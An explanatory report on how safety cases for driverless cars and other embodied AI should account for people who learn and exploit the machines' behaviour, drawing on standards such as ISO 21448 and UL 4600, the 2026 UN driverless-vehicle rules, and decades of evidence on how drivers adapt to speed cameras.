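# Safety cases for autonomous systems when people adapt to and exploit them

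## What a safety case is and what an adaptive adversary is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The idea predates self-driving cars, and UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, took its definition from a British Ministry of Defence standard, according to Philip Koopman and William Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The proposal requires manufacturers to document a safety case and keep monitoring safety after deployment, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

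Driverless taxis, delivery robots and drones are forms of embodied AI, which Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, distinguish from purely virtual AI by its ability to act in the physical world. These machines work among people who didn't buy them and have had no training on them. Most of the evidence in a safety case treats those people's behavior as fixed, but some of them watch the machine, work out what it will do next, and use that knowledge to get something they want.

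### The parts of a safety case

The maker of a hypothetical driverless taxi wants to support the claim that it stops for people in the road. Nobody can test this claim as a whole, so the maker splits it into smaller ones: the sensors detect a person in time, the software orders the brakes on, and the brakes stop the car in the distance available. The maker supports each smaller claim with evidence, such as track tests, simulation runs and logs from supervised driving. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In it, the maker has to explain, for instance, why a few hundred runs at a dummy on a test track justify confidence that the taxi will stop for people on a school street in November.

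UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600, uses almost the same example in its guidance for autonomous trucks, where it asks what happens if a pedestrian enters the roadway unexpectedly. A safety case for a fleet contains answers to thousands of such questions. Each answer describes how perception, prediction, braking, steering and fallback behaviour respond, the timing the maker has assumed, the evidence that supports the response, and the remaining risk.

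That last item, the risk that remains after all protective measures, is called residual risk. Suppose the taxi drives at 40 kilometres per hour, takes half a second to react, and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It travels about 5.6 metres before the brakes act and another 10.3 metres while slowing down, so it needs roughly 16 metres to stop. It cannot stop in time if a person steps out 10 metres ahead. The maker can lower the speed or fit better brakes, but there will always be some distance within which the car cannot stop. The claim of acceptable safety therefore rests partly on how often people step out that close, which the car's hardware does not determine.

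The claim also holds only within an operational design domain, the conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. These usually cover places, weather, speeds and traffic, but not what people along the route have learned about the car. Koopman and Widen argue more generally that designers cannot assume that they have fully characterised the environment or that it will stay the same. They would drop the phrase "given environment" from the definition of a safety case, because a driverless car must also cope when it is outside its intended conditions.

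A defeater is a reason which, if true, would undermine a claim in the safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that unexpected wind shear or turbulence may occur higher up. After a review of 46 papers, *Defeater Cards* concludes that engineers document defeaters poorly. It proposes a standard record for each defeater, including the risk that remains after mitigation and the events that should prompt a reassessment. For the taxi, one defeater would be that people learn it always stops and start stepping out closer to it.

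The maker needs measurements from the road to find out whether such a thing has happened. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines a safety performance indicator as a measurement paired with a threshold and tied to a particular claim. A count of the pedestrians one camera missed is not an indicator by itself, because it means little until someone has determined how many misses the rest of the system can tolerate. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the argument needs repair. Some indicators make sense only for a whole fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be the one allowed or the start of a trend.

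The choice of indicator matters. If the taxi's maker tracks only missed detections, its figures can stay good while the number of people stepping out in front of the cars triples.

### Four sources of harm

A driverless vehicle can cause harm because a part fails at random, its design or perception is limited, a person makes an honest mistake, or a person has learned how the vehicle behaves and exploits that behavior.

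The most familiar problem is random failure, such as a radar unit dying or a connector corroding. Engineers can estimate how often such parts fail, install backups, and design the car to stop safely when one fails. Problems can also start outside the car. Koopman and Widen include an incident in which a line of robotaxis came to a standstill in San Francisco in 2023, apparently because a concert on other streets had overloaded the cellular network.

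A limit of design or perception can cause harm even when every part is working. One robotaxi in the same collection was following an articulated bus, tracked the front half but disregarded the rear half, and drove into the bus. Another struck a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had thrown into its path, stopped, lost track of the person, and then pulled over with the person underneath. Each situation like these may be very rare, but there may be a great many kinds. If so, a maker may be unable to find enough of them before deployment.

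A driver might make an honest mistake by switching on a system meant for limited-access highways on a road with cross traffic, or by trusting the system and no longer paying attention. One American investigation covered at least 14 crashes into emergency vehicles, with 15 injuries and one death. According to Koopman and Widen, these crashes all involved a driving automation system that enforced neither its operating limits nor the driver's attention well enough.

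Mistakes of this kind do depend on how the machine behaves. In a 2019 paper on road testing, Koopman and Beth Osyk argued that a human supervisor's job gets harder as the automation improves. But a driver whose attention drifts is still making a mistake, whereas one who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool the attention monitor is exploiting the machine.

What separates that driver from every other source of harm shows up in a simple formula. Write the expected harm from a design *d* as

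H(*d*) = Σ P(*a*) × h(*d*, *a*)

where *a* runs over the things that might happen around the car, P(*a*) is how likely each one is, and h(*d*, *a*) is the harm to expect when the design meets it. For weather, P(*a*) stays where it was when the maker changes the design. Wind shear does not become more common because a drone has learned to handle it. A better radar fails less often than the old one, and it goes on failing less often. With people who have watched the car, the probability depends on the design itself, and P(*a*) has to become P(*a* | *d*).

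Suppose, using invented figures, that people step out inside the taxi's stopping distance once per 100,000 kilometres, and that one in 50 of these events causes an injury. That gives one injury per 5 million kilometres. If local people learn that the taxi always brakes and step out four times as often, the rate rises to one injury per 1.25 million kilometres, with the same car and the same software. If the maker then fits better brakes that halve the chance of injury per event, but people notice and step out twice as often again, the injury rate stays the same.

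Adversarial risk analysis is a method for making decisions against intelligent opponents. It relies on P(*a*), the probability that the opponent takes action *a*, which Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) call the most difficult quantity to obtain in practice in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*. In their approach, the analyst assigns probabilities to what the opponent wants, believes and can do, draws many samples from them, computes the opponent's best move for each sample, and counts how often each move comes up. Even then, the analyst may be wrong about how the opponent makes decisions, since he may calculate, follow a rule of thumb or act at random. The method is attractive for autonomous taxis because the people they encounter mostly just want to cross the street. Classical game theory tends to assume that the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible, which leads to expensive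 protection against these people.

Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that risk methods built for engineered systems generally fail against people who gather information and research their options before acting. They add that an estimate of where an attacker will strike can be less accurate than a random guess if the attacker uses the estimate to choose a different target. Terrorists are an extreme case, and nearly all pedestrians are nothing like them, but the same problem can arise with anyone who can find out what the other side expects and has something to gain from doing otherwise.

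People responded to a safety measure in this way in a small experiment. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), Soni and Fox had 27 volunteers each cross 20 times in front of a real self-driving vehicle. The car decided automatically whether to slow down, and a person on board could cut the power at any moment. In about 540 crossings the car touched nobody, and the person on board made three emergency stops. Afterwards the volunteers involved all reported that they had been deliberately testing that person, and that they would have been less aggressive without the safeguard. The evidence is thin, because it rests on three events and the volunteers' own explanations, and Soni and Fox had limited the car to 0.2 metres per second. But it does show the effect appearing within a single session, among people with no grudge against the car.

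### Strategic humans and adaptive adversaries

A strategic human is a person who changes their behaviour in response to how a machine behaves in order to gain something, with or without malice. The most common example is the pedestrian who steps out because the car will stop. The pedestrian gains a few seconds and wishes the passengers no harm. Robotics researchers call the result the freezing robot problem, in which a machine that yields to everyone in a busy place may hardly move. Soni and Fox write that people quickly learn they can push in front of such a machine.

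He has nonetheless found an exploit, a repeatable way of making a system do what its operator does not want. A person who stumbles into the road and makes the taxi brake has found an exploit only if they know that it will brake tomorrow as well.

An adaptive adversary is a strategic human, or a group of them, who gains by undermining the system's purpose or safety and who changes method when countered. For example, someone might stand in front of the taxi to trap it because he wants to rob the passenger or keep driverless cars off his street. If the operator reprograms the taxi to edge around anyone who stands still, he brings a friend or a shopping trolley to help block it. The pedestrian in a hurry may well give up once the taxi sounds its horn, since he loses little by waiting. The adversary wants the taxi to stop, so he looks for a way around each fix.

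An adaptive adversary need not be hostile, though hostility usually makes a person more persistent. A commuter who bears no ill will but finds a new way to force the taxi to yield each time the operator blocks the old one is also an adaptive adversary. Motive matters to the safety case mainly because it affects which countermeasures will work. A horn, a fine or a few seconds' delay can deter someone who wants a small convenience, but does very little against someone whose aim is to stop the car.

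Strategic behaviour is harder to distinguish from habit when observed from outside. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, found that human drivers cut in about two metres closer to Waymo's driverless cars than to other vehicles, but could not tell whether the drivers were deliberately exploiting the cars or unconsciously adjusting to their reliable braking. Either way, the car faces shorter gaps than its designers would expect from ordinary traffic. The difference shows when the maker responds, because only the drivers who were exploiting the car deliberately will look for another method.

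A safety case should specify who or what is responsible for preventing misuse and intentional abuse of an autonomous system. Koopman's slides *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025) treat a safety case that leaves this out as incomplete.

### "Adversarial" scenarios in simulation

In simulation, developers use "adversarial" to describe a hard scenario that software has searched for. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a good recent example, a system called CARS. A safety case full of such adversarial tests can appear to have dealt with adaptive people when it has not.

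CARS takes control of the nearby vehicle most likely to come into conflict with the car under test. A model trained on recorded traffic proposes the vehicle's movements, and reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, pushes them towards a crash. The software earns points for closing in on the car and a bonus for hitting it. Any program can cause a crash by swerving into someone at the last moment, so the researchers replay each collision with a model of a careful and competent driver in place of the car's own software. If that driver would have avoided the crash, the failure counts against the car. On a set of urban driving data, the careful driver would have avoided 88.7 per cent of the collisions, about twice the share for the best rival method.

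That is useful evidence about the limits of design and perception, because it finds crashes the car should have avoided, but it isn't evidence about how people adapt. The attacking program adjusts during training and then stays fixed, and no person learns from the car or gains from the crash. Xiao and colleagues ran the program without retraining on Chinese highways and German roundabouts, where 76.4 and 57.5 per cent of the collisions, respectively, were still attributed to the car. It was also nearly as effective against different driving software. A fixed program that works in many settings is useful for testing, but it is a poor model of someone who studies one company's taxis on one street. All the simulated road users were vehicles, so the simulation leaves out the pedestrian who steps out. Even a perfect search of this kind would supply only h(*d*, *a*), the harm if a given manoeuvre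 occurs, and not how often people will choose that manoeuvre once they know it works.

### Why speed cameras are useful evidence

No driverless fleet has a long enough record for us to see how people adapt to a machine over many years, but automated enforcement does. Automated enforcement uses cameras and similar devices to detect traffic offences and issue penalties without a police officer present. A speed camera applies a fixed rule, usually at a place that local drivers soon know. Drivers it catches can lose money or their licence, so they have had a motive to study it, and decades to do so. Over that time, authorities and researchers have measured the results, including speeds near the cameras, crashes, and offences for which nobody could identify the vehicle. This record is a guide to how a large and motivated public treats a machine whose rule it has worked out, but not to how badly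 a driverless car might fail, because a camera cannot run anyone over.

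## What standards and regulations say about deliberate interference

Companies write safety cases for driverless cars using published standards that mention people who misuse or attack a vehicle. But the standards classify interference by motive and method, and some of what people do on the street doesn't fit well into any of the categories.

### What the standards include and leave out

ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), covers harm that cars can cause when nothing in them has broken. In one of its examples, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on the highway. ISO calls the weakness in the system a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. An older series, ISO 26262, covers broken parts and software faults.

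ISO 21448 addresses human behaviour mainly as misuse, which it defines as "usage in a way not intended by the manufacturer or the service provider". Some misuse makes the car behave dangerously, as when a driver turns on a highway feature in town and the car misses a stop sign. Other misuse doesn't change the car's behaviour but makes an accident worse or harder to avoid, as when a driver who should be supervising falls asleep or a passenger unbuckles a seat belt while the car is moving. The manufacturer has to analyse both kinds where they are reasonably foreseeable. The standard's table assigning causes of harm to various standards refers to misuse by "the user or by other road participants", so ISO 21448 also covers people outside the car.

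However, ISO excludes from misuse any deliberate alterations to the system and use of it "with the intention to cause harm". Also out of scope are cybersecurity threats and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which ISO calls feature abuse. The table assigns attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, but has no row for feature abuse.

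A standard about the limits of sensors and software cannot cover every risk, and few people would want a car maker to be responsible for everything a determined vandal might do. But a safety case makes a claim about the whole system in its real surroundings, so a maker that leaves feature abuse out of its ISO 21448 work still has to address it elsewhere or state openly that the claim does not cover it.

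UL 4600 has a wider scope. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is still the latest, and it covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse, as well as physical attacks such as damage to a sensor. It also covers interactions with people who are not operating the vehicle, and gives pedestrians as the example. It leaves out most details of information security, apart from a general requirement for a security plan and some points specific to autonomous vehicles.

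Much of UL 4600 consists of lists of things a safety team should consider, which UL calls prompt elements. UL treats these lists as incomplete and expects design teams to add whatever matters for their vehicle and its operational design domain. On a fair reading, a company whose taxis work where people have learned to block them would have to add the methods used there. The standard provides no way of knowing how many methods the company has missed.

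BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025), the British edition of the newer ISO/TS 5083, gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of systems that do all the driving within set conditions, including some that need a person ready to take over. It covers everything from design to activities after deployment, and outlines cybersecurity considerations. BSI notes that the document exempts any system already in operation or under development when it was published. It therefore does not apply to robotaxis that were carrying passengers by then, though they can still follow it.

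### Four cases

Four kinds of behaviour show where these boundaries run: a pedestrian steps out because he knows the car will stop, someone traps a car with a traffic cone, someone aims a light at a sensor, and an occupant defeats the monitor meant to check on him. The table gives the most natural reading of each document's scope and definitions. The column for ISO/SAE 21434 follows the division of labour that ISO 21448 sets out.

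| Case | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out, knowing the car will stop | Covered as a traffic event; unclear whether it is also misuse | No | Covered |
| Traffic cone traps a car | Unclear; a maker could call it feature abuse | Probably not | Covered as abuse |
| Light aimed at a sensor | Natural glare covered; deliberate dazzling probably not | Probably, if the sensor's weakness counts as a security vulnerability | Covered as a physical attack |
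| Occupant defeats a monitor | Inattention covered; defeating the monitor probably not | Only if he tampers with the electronics | Covered in a driverless vehicle, but not for a driver who should be supervising |

ISO lists other road users among the surroundings that can affect a vehicle, so a car that brakes too late for a pedestrian has an insufficiency, and the maker must reduce the risk or show that it is acceptable. It is less clear whether the pedestrian is misusing the car. ISO defines misuse as usage, its examples all concern drivers or passengers, and somebody crossing the road is not ordinarily using the car. But the table's reference to other road participants would have little purpose if only people inside the car could misuse it. The wider reading, which includes pedestrians, is probably right, but a maker could defend the narrower one.

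This pedestrian poses a bigger difficulty if the car stops for him every time, because it has then not behaved hazardously and there is no obvious insufficiency to correct. Yet the car must make emergency stops more often, and each stop carries some chance of injury. ISO gives an example of an acceptance criterion (the level of risk a maker undertakes not to exceed) that uses traffic statistics to set a rate of one accident per given number of kilometres. Such statistics are a sensible basis for deciding how much harm is tolerable, but they would be a poor guide to how often people will step out, because they come from roads where most drivers were human and a pedestrian could not count on them to stop.

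The cone falls entirely within this ambiguity. The person who places it has not altered the system or broken into its software, and often does not mean to injure anybody. But the act is deliberate, and trapping a taxi is not part of its intended use. Two makers could therefore both claim to have followed ISO 21448, even if one classified the cone as feature abuse and took it no further under the standard, while the other classified it as foreseeable misuse by another road participant and analysed it in full.

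ISO's vocabulary also makes a trapped car look safer than it may be. When a trip cannot continue, the car should reach what ISO calls a minimal risk condition, a state that reduces risk, which in practice often means stopping. A car that waits behind a cone on a quiet street has arguably done what it should. But if it is blocking a fire engine, or if the person with the cone wants to rob the passenger, standing still may be the most dangerous thing it can do. UL's word "abuse" fits the cone much better, and with it the maker does not have to argue about whether the person outside was "using" anything.

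A car cannot reliably distinguish a light aimed at its camera to dazzle it from an innocent one. Low sun, a badly adjusted headlamp and a prankster's powerful torch can all wash out the same part of the image. The sun and the headlamp fall under ISO 21448. If the torch counts as an attack on a vulnerability, it falls under ISO/SAE 21434, and a different team may handle it. The safety team can then say that attacks belong to security, and the security team, if it thinks mainly of intrusions through the car's network connections, can say that glare belongs to safety. Making a camera cope well with the sun should also help it cope with a torch, but a person can choose to dazzle the car when it will do most harm.

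An occupant who defeats a monitor can fall on both sides of ISO's line between foreseeable misuse and intentional alteration. ISO counts a driver falling asleep as misuse, whether or not a monitoring system detects it. If the monitor fails to detect foreseeable misuse of this kind, that failure is an insufficiency the maker must consider. But ISO excludes "intentional alterations made to the system's operation" from foreseeable misuse. A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel has certainly changed how the system operates, even though he has changed no software and cut no wires. It would also be hard to deny that he is violating the system's intended use.

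ISO 21448 covers drivers who are merely careless, but not those who deliberately get round a monitor. As a monitor improves, it catches more of the careless drivers, so a larger share of the remaining misbehaviour is deliberate and falls outside the standard's scope, even though some of it is a response to the improvement.

UL 4600 does not close this gap for cars with a human supervisor, because it assumes that the vehicle operates without one and leaves out driver vigilance. But in a robotaxi with no driver, a passenger who fools a seat-belt sensor or an interior camera is committing the kind of foreseeable misuse that the standard includes.

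### The United Nations rules

Standards of this kind are mostly voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes them binding. The rules that the UN's vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026 will carry more weight, because governments apply them when deciding which vehicles to allow on the road. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum held two votes on matching sets of rules. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote and unanimously adopted what is now UN Regulation No. 185. Under that agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China, which are not parties to the 1958 agreement, were among 13 countries that voted to add the same rules to a 1998 agreement, as Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The 1998 agreement does not require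 countries to accept each other's approvals.

Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted and enter into force about 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a formal notice dated 30 July 2026. This timing matches the estimate of January 2027 that CTV News quoted from an official of the working party behind the rules. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in roughly one month, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gave late July 2026.

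The global technical regulation has no equivalent single date when it starts to bind manufacturers. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each party is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of it into national rules. A party that decides it cannot do so gives its reason in writing.

Both texts rely heavily on the safety case. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). For adaptive behaviour, this is a better starting point than a fixed list of tests, because a manufacturer can revise a safety case when people invent new tricks. Whether it does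 depends on what the manufacturer looks for and what the authority asks to see.

UN News reports that the regulation also requires an automated system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, but strategic behaviour complicates that comparison. In the previous section's invented example, the taxi injured someone in one of every 50 encounters, or once per 1.25 million kilometres after people had learned to step out four times as often. Suppose a competent human driver would injure someone in one of every 25 encounters, but people still step out in front of human drivers only once per 100,000 kilometres. The human driver would then injure someone once per 2.5 million kilometres. A manufacturer that compares the two scenario by scenario would report that the taxi clearly meets the benchmark, because it is half as likely to injure someone in any given encounter, even though it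 injures people twice as often per kilometre.

The UN text covers people outside the vehicle. It defines the term "Other Road User", and experts reviewing the draft considered a proposal to extend the term to animals, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Another provision concerns unreasonable disruption to traffic, and it seems to cover a car trapped by a cone. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal for interpreting this provision, under which the car may still interact normally with traffic, for instance by slowing for lights or waiting at an unprotected turn. These examples help with ordinary driving but do not settle whether a car disrupts traffic unreasonably when someone has deliberately made it stop.

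The rules come closer to addressing deliberate misuse where they deal with the person who may have to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the system judges whether that person is paying attention partly by where he is looking. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that he must also be physically positioned to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. Their proposal would also let him look at any of several relevant areas instead of just one. GlobalAutoRegs summarizes the proposal as a clarification of the words "suitably engaged", not as a measure against cheating. It would probably still help against cheating, because a picture of an attentive face that might pass a camera check could not take hold of the wheel.

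Separate rules still govern deliberate attacks on the electronics. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the new framework as consistent with existing UN regulations on cybersecurity and software updates. It is therefore still unclear how the rules apply to a light aimed at a camera.

Some of this could become clearer soon. UN experts are preparing a document to help authorities interpret the new rules, and the forum may adopt that document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Including a few worked examples of people who block a car, dazzle it or push in front of it would take little effort and remove a good deal of doubt.

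A separate proposal could make exploitation easier. In October 2026 Japan proposed technical requirements for a lamp that would show other people when a vehicle is driving itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the lamp is meant to improve public acceptance and help with traffic management and enforcement, and about 70 per cent of respondents in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany supported making the difference visible from outside. Those aims are reasonable, but the lamp would also let a hurried pedestrian or an impatient driver see which vehicles are likely to give way. A manufacturer that fits it should not assume that people will go on behaving as they did before.

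### European, American and Chinese rules

The European Union already had rules for approving fully automated vehicles, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The regulation requires manufacturers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users, in the relevant scenarios and throughout the system's lifetime. A manufacturer cannot honestly claim that risks will stay reasonable for that long without some view of how people will behave towards the car years after its release. An amendment incorporated in the March 2026 version widened the regulation's scope and aligned several definitions with the UN framework, according to the European Commission's recitals.

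The United States is revising its voluntary guidance. Its road safety regulator opened a public consultation on 31 July 2026 that lists 15 possible chapters, including the safety case, emergency responders, work zones, remote assistance and continuous safety monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs. None of the chapter titles refers to misuse or deliberate interference, but several chapters could cover the subject. It could also be added, since comments are due to stay open until at least July 2027.

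China mentions misuse more directly. Its mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, came out on 30 July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reports the industry ministry as saying that the standard covers the core of the UN regulation and does more to train and inform users, to guard against misuse and abuse. Training may well reduce owners' honest mistakes, but it does much less to stop owners who knowingly get round the rules, and pedestrians don't receive it.

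### Present on the list, without a rate

UL 4600 explicitly names misuse, abuse and physical attack, so it does not neglect deliberate interference. ISO 21448 partly does, because it includes other road participants but excludes much of what a persistent one might do. More importantly, the scope and definitions of both standards identify kinds of interference without linking their frequency to what people have learned about the vehicle. ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition allows for a probability that changes with the design, but it does not prompt anyone to look for one.

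A maker can therefore list the pedestrian, show that the car brakes for him, use a frequency taken from ordinary traffic, and treat the item as closed. In-service monitoring may later show that the frequency was wrong, but by then people will have learned how the cars behave.

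## How drivers learn to work around speed cameras

Most drivers who work around a speed camera slow down where it measures them and speed up again afterwards. Some hide their number plates or destroy the camera. Slowing down only near the camera is harder to detect, because the camera may record few offences even when many people speed elsewhere on the road.

### Four types of driver

A 1991 British law let police prosecute speeding drivers on the evidence of an automatic camera alone, and the transport department soon commissioned Brunel University to study how drivers responded. *The effects of speed cameras* (Corbett and Simon, 1999) describes the study, which ran from 1993 to 1996 and included 12 postal surveys of 6,879 drivers in five English police areas and interviews with 105 of them. All the surveys concerned urban roads with a 30 mph limit and a history of speed-related accidents.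 Corbett and Simon sorted the drivers into four types by what they said about their own driving.

| Type | Behaviour on the surveyed road | Share of each sample |
|---|---|---|
| Conformers | Kept close to the limit before the cameras came, and still do | 29–54% |
| Deterred | Slowed down along the road because of the cameras | 36–61% |
| Manipulators | Drive well above the limit, but slow down at the cameras | 3–14% |
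| Defiers | Drive well above the limit all along the road | 1–7% |

These shares are a poor guide to drivers in general. The researchers chose people by their speed on one occasion and looked for manipulators and defiers, but found few of either. But fast drivers were not candid, since between 80 and 98 per cent of those observed at 38 mph or more reported a usual speed in a lower band. Corbett and Simon also cite a representative 1997 survey by Lex, in which a third of drivers claimed to behave like manipulators and another third said they didn't bother about cameras. The wording may explain part of the difference, since a Brunel manipulator had to admit to driving "well above the speed limit". The true share of manipulators in the 1990s could have been anywhere from a few per cent to a third.

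The manipulators were the youngest group. They reported the highest speeds before the cameras arrived and had the highest accident rate, though not by much. Like the defiers, they were more likely than other drivers to have a company car or a high-performance car. They thought they knew where the cameras were, how they worked and how to get past them without a fine. They approved of cameras less than other drivers did, but most of those who had never been caught by one still favoured them. The manipulators were therefore acting strategically but without much malice, since they broadly supported the system they were exploiting.

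The types describe how someone drives on a given road better than they describe a fixed character. One man who called himself a conformer had been fined and had cut his speed to about 35 mph, but he still slowed for cameras and accelerated away from them. On other roads with cameras, some manipulators and defiers drove like deterred drivers, perhaps because they knew those roads less well.

Four of the surveys followed the introduction of a single camera in Surrey, where drivers had no experience of speed cameras. Of the drivers surveyed two months afterwards, 27 per cent said they had usually kept to the limit before the camera came. Nearly two-thirds said they did so now, and at least four-fifths said they did so at the camera itself. The improvement held at six months. At eight months speeds had risen slightly, by an amount that could easily have been chance. Other cameras had begun operating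 in the county by then, which may have hidden some weakening of the first camera's effect, and eight months is short compared with how long a camera operates.

Hampshire put up camera warning signs without installing any cameras. The share of drivers who said they kept to the limit rose from two-fifths to two-thirds within two months, and was still three-fifths four months later. About three-quarters of the drivers who kept slowing down after the first two months said one reason was that the risk of a fine might be higher than they had thought, although nobody had added a camera or another sign near the road by the six-month survey. Drivers were responding to what they believed about the system, and their false belief was nearly as effective as a true one for at least six months.

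Corbett and Simon therefore advised the government to make roadside cameras less visible but keep the warning signs, so that drivers would know cameras were in the area but not exactly where. They also wanted police to keep using mobile cameras, even if there were fewer of them than the publicity implied. Later research mostly supports them. In *Effectiveness of speed cameras in reducing speed*, Amancio, Cecy Gadda and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 studies and concluded that hidden cameras work best, because drivers cannot wait until they see one before slowing down. But hidden cameras only deter drivers who know they are in use. In one survey from the review, drivers felt more exposed to fixed cameras than to mobile ones, presumably because they noticed the fixed ones more.

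### Speeds on either side of a camera

De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioural effects of fixed speed cameras on motorways*, measured how abruptly drivers brake for a camera and how soon they speed up again, which surveys cannot show. They studied two sites in Flanders, both with a limit of 120 km/h, and recorded speeds at five points on each road, from 3 kilometres before the camera to 3.8 kilometres after it. They took these measurements before and after the cameras were installed, and used comparison locations to allow for general trends.

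At the cameras, average speed fell by 6.4 km/h and the odds of a driver exceeding the limit fell by 80 per cent. If 40 drivers in 100 had been speeding before, a fall of that size would leave about 12. At the other points, speeds fell little or not at all. Drivers braked sharply before the camera and accelerated after it, so a graph of speed along the road is V-shaped. Researchers call this the kangaroo effect, or kangaroo jump.

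An evaluation that measured speed only beside the camera would have shown a large success on a road where people mostly drove as fast as before. A driverless car's safety case can go wrong in the same way if its evidence about human behaviour comes only from places where people know someone is watching. The Flemish evidence covers just two sites, and five measuring points cannot show exactly where drivers started to brake, but the contrast between speeds at the camera and on the rest of the road is hard to explain unless drivers were slowing down for the camera.

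In *Impact of Speed Limit Enforcement Cameras on Speed Behavior* (2024), Amancio, Gadda and colleagues fitted volunteers' own cars in Curitiba, in southern Brazil, with video cameras and a GPS receiver that logged speed every second. They did not tell the drivers what the research was about. They discarded trips in which traffic, a red light or a car in front left the driver no chance to speed. This reduced the sample from 32 drivers and 992 trips to 13 drivers and 116 trips, covering 16 speed cameras.

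Average speed fell by only 0.69 km/h, or 1.33 per cent, around the cameras. These figures imply that drivers approached at about 52 km/h on roads with a 60 km/h limit, so many had no reason to slow down. Curitiba has also had speed cameras since 1992, so its drivers had had plenty of time to get used to them. Individual speed profiles varied more than the small average suggests. Some showed the kangaroo jump. Others showed what the researchers call compensation, in which drivers left the camera faster than they had approached it, as if to make up lost time. In a third pattern, the "cobra strike", drivers barely slowed for the camera and then sped up after it. The sample of 13 drivers is too small to show how common each pattern is.

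Compensation could make a stretch of road worse than it was before. Amancio and colleagues cite measurements by Oliveira and colleagues, who found 40 per cent of drivers over the limit 200 metres past a camera, compared with 33.6 per cent on similar roads without cameras. This is at best weak evidence of compensation, since cities tend to put cameras where people already speed.

Bogotá had 90 fixed cameras on its main roads by May 2020, and cut the limit on most of those roads from 60 to 50 km/h. Deaths per kilometre fell most on the stretches with cameras, especially among pedestrians. But in 2021, deaths among motorcyclists rose sharply on stretches within 500 metres of a camera. Riders making up time between cameras would explain this rise, but so might the growth in motorcycle use during the pandemic, and the crash reports do not record who was at fault.

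In Norway, the transport research institute TØI found 22 per cent fewer injury crashes on stretches running from 100 metres before a camera to 1 kilometre after it. It found no statistically significant change within 100 metres of the camera, or on stretches extending 3 kilometres beyond it. If drivers were accelerating away dangerously, crashes should have increased in the first kilometre. Overall, the kangaroo effect seems to limit the benefit of fixed cameras more than it causes new harm, with Bogotá's motorcyclists as a possible exception.

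### Fading deterrence and the French programme

France introduced cameras later than Britain and on a national scale. The first began operating in November 2003, and by the end of 2013 there were about 4,100. In *Improving the safety effect of speed camera programs through innovations*, Blais and Carnis (2015) tested whether the level or slope of monthly national crash figures from 2000 to 2011 changed when the cameras arrived. After allowing for seasons, the existing trend and several other measures, they associated the programme with a fall of 19.7 per cent in deaths and injury crashes.

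The cameras may not have caused the whole decline. The study had no comparison country, and France raised its penalties for drink-driving in July 2003, so close to the start of the programme that the statistical model could not include both. The downward trend also began around July 2002, when President Chirac declared road safety a national priority, over a year before the first cameras were installed. Some drivers may have slowed down because of the news alone, much as drivers did for the empty signs in Hampshire.

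Earlier work by the same researchers had found that the programme's effect was strongest at the start. Additional cameras kept deaths down, but each one achieved less than the last, and the effect on non-fatal injuries shrank over time. Blais and Carnis suggest that drivers who respond to the threat of a fine had already slowed down, and those still crashing had never responded to it. Another possible explanation is that drivers may have learned to avoid fines without slowing down overall. Moving the cameras around should help if drivers have learned where they are, but would do little about people who ignore them.

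Fading is common elsewhere, though far from universal. Amancio and colleagues found ten studies in which speeds dropped sharply after cameras arrived and then partly rose again, which they call the "pendulum effect". In one of these, on Italian roads, the researchers thought drivers had gradually noticed that the system, which operated only at certain secret times, did not always issue fines. But a Dutch programme kept its effect for five years, and in two other studies speeds kept falling.

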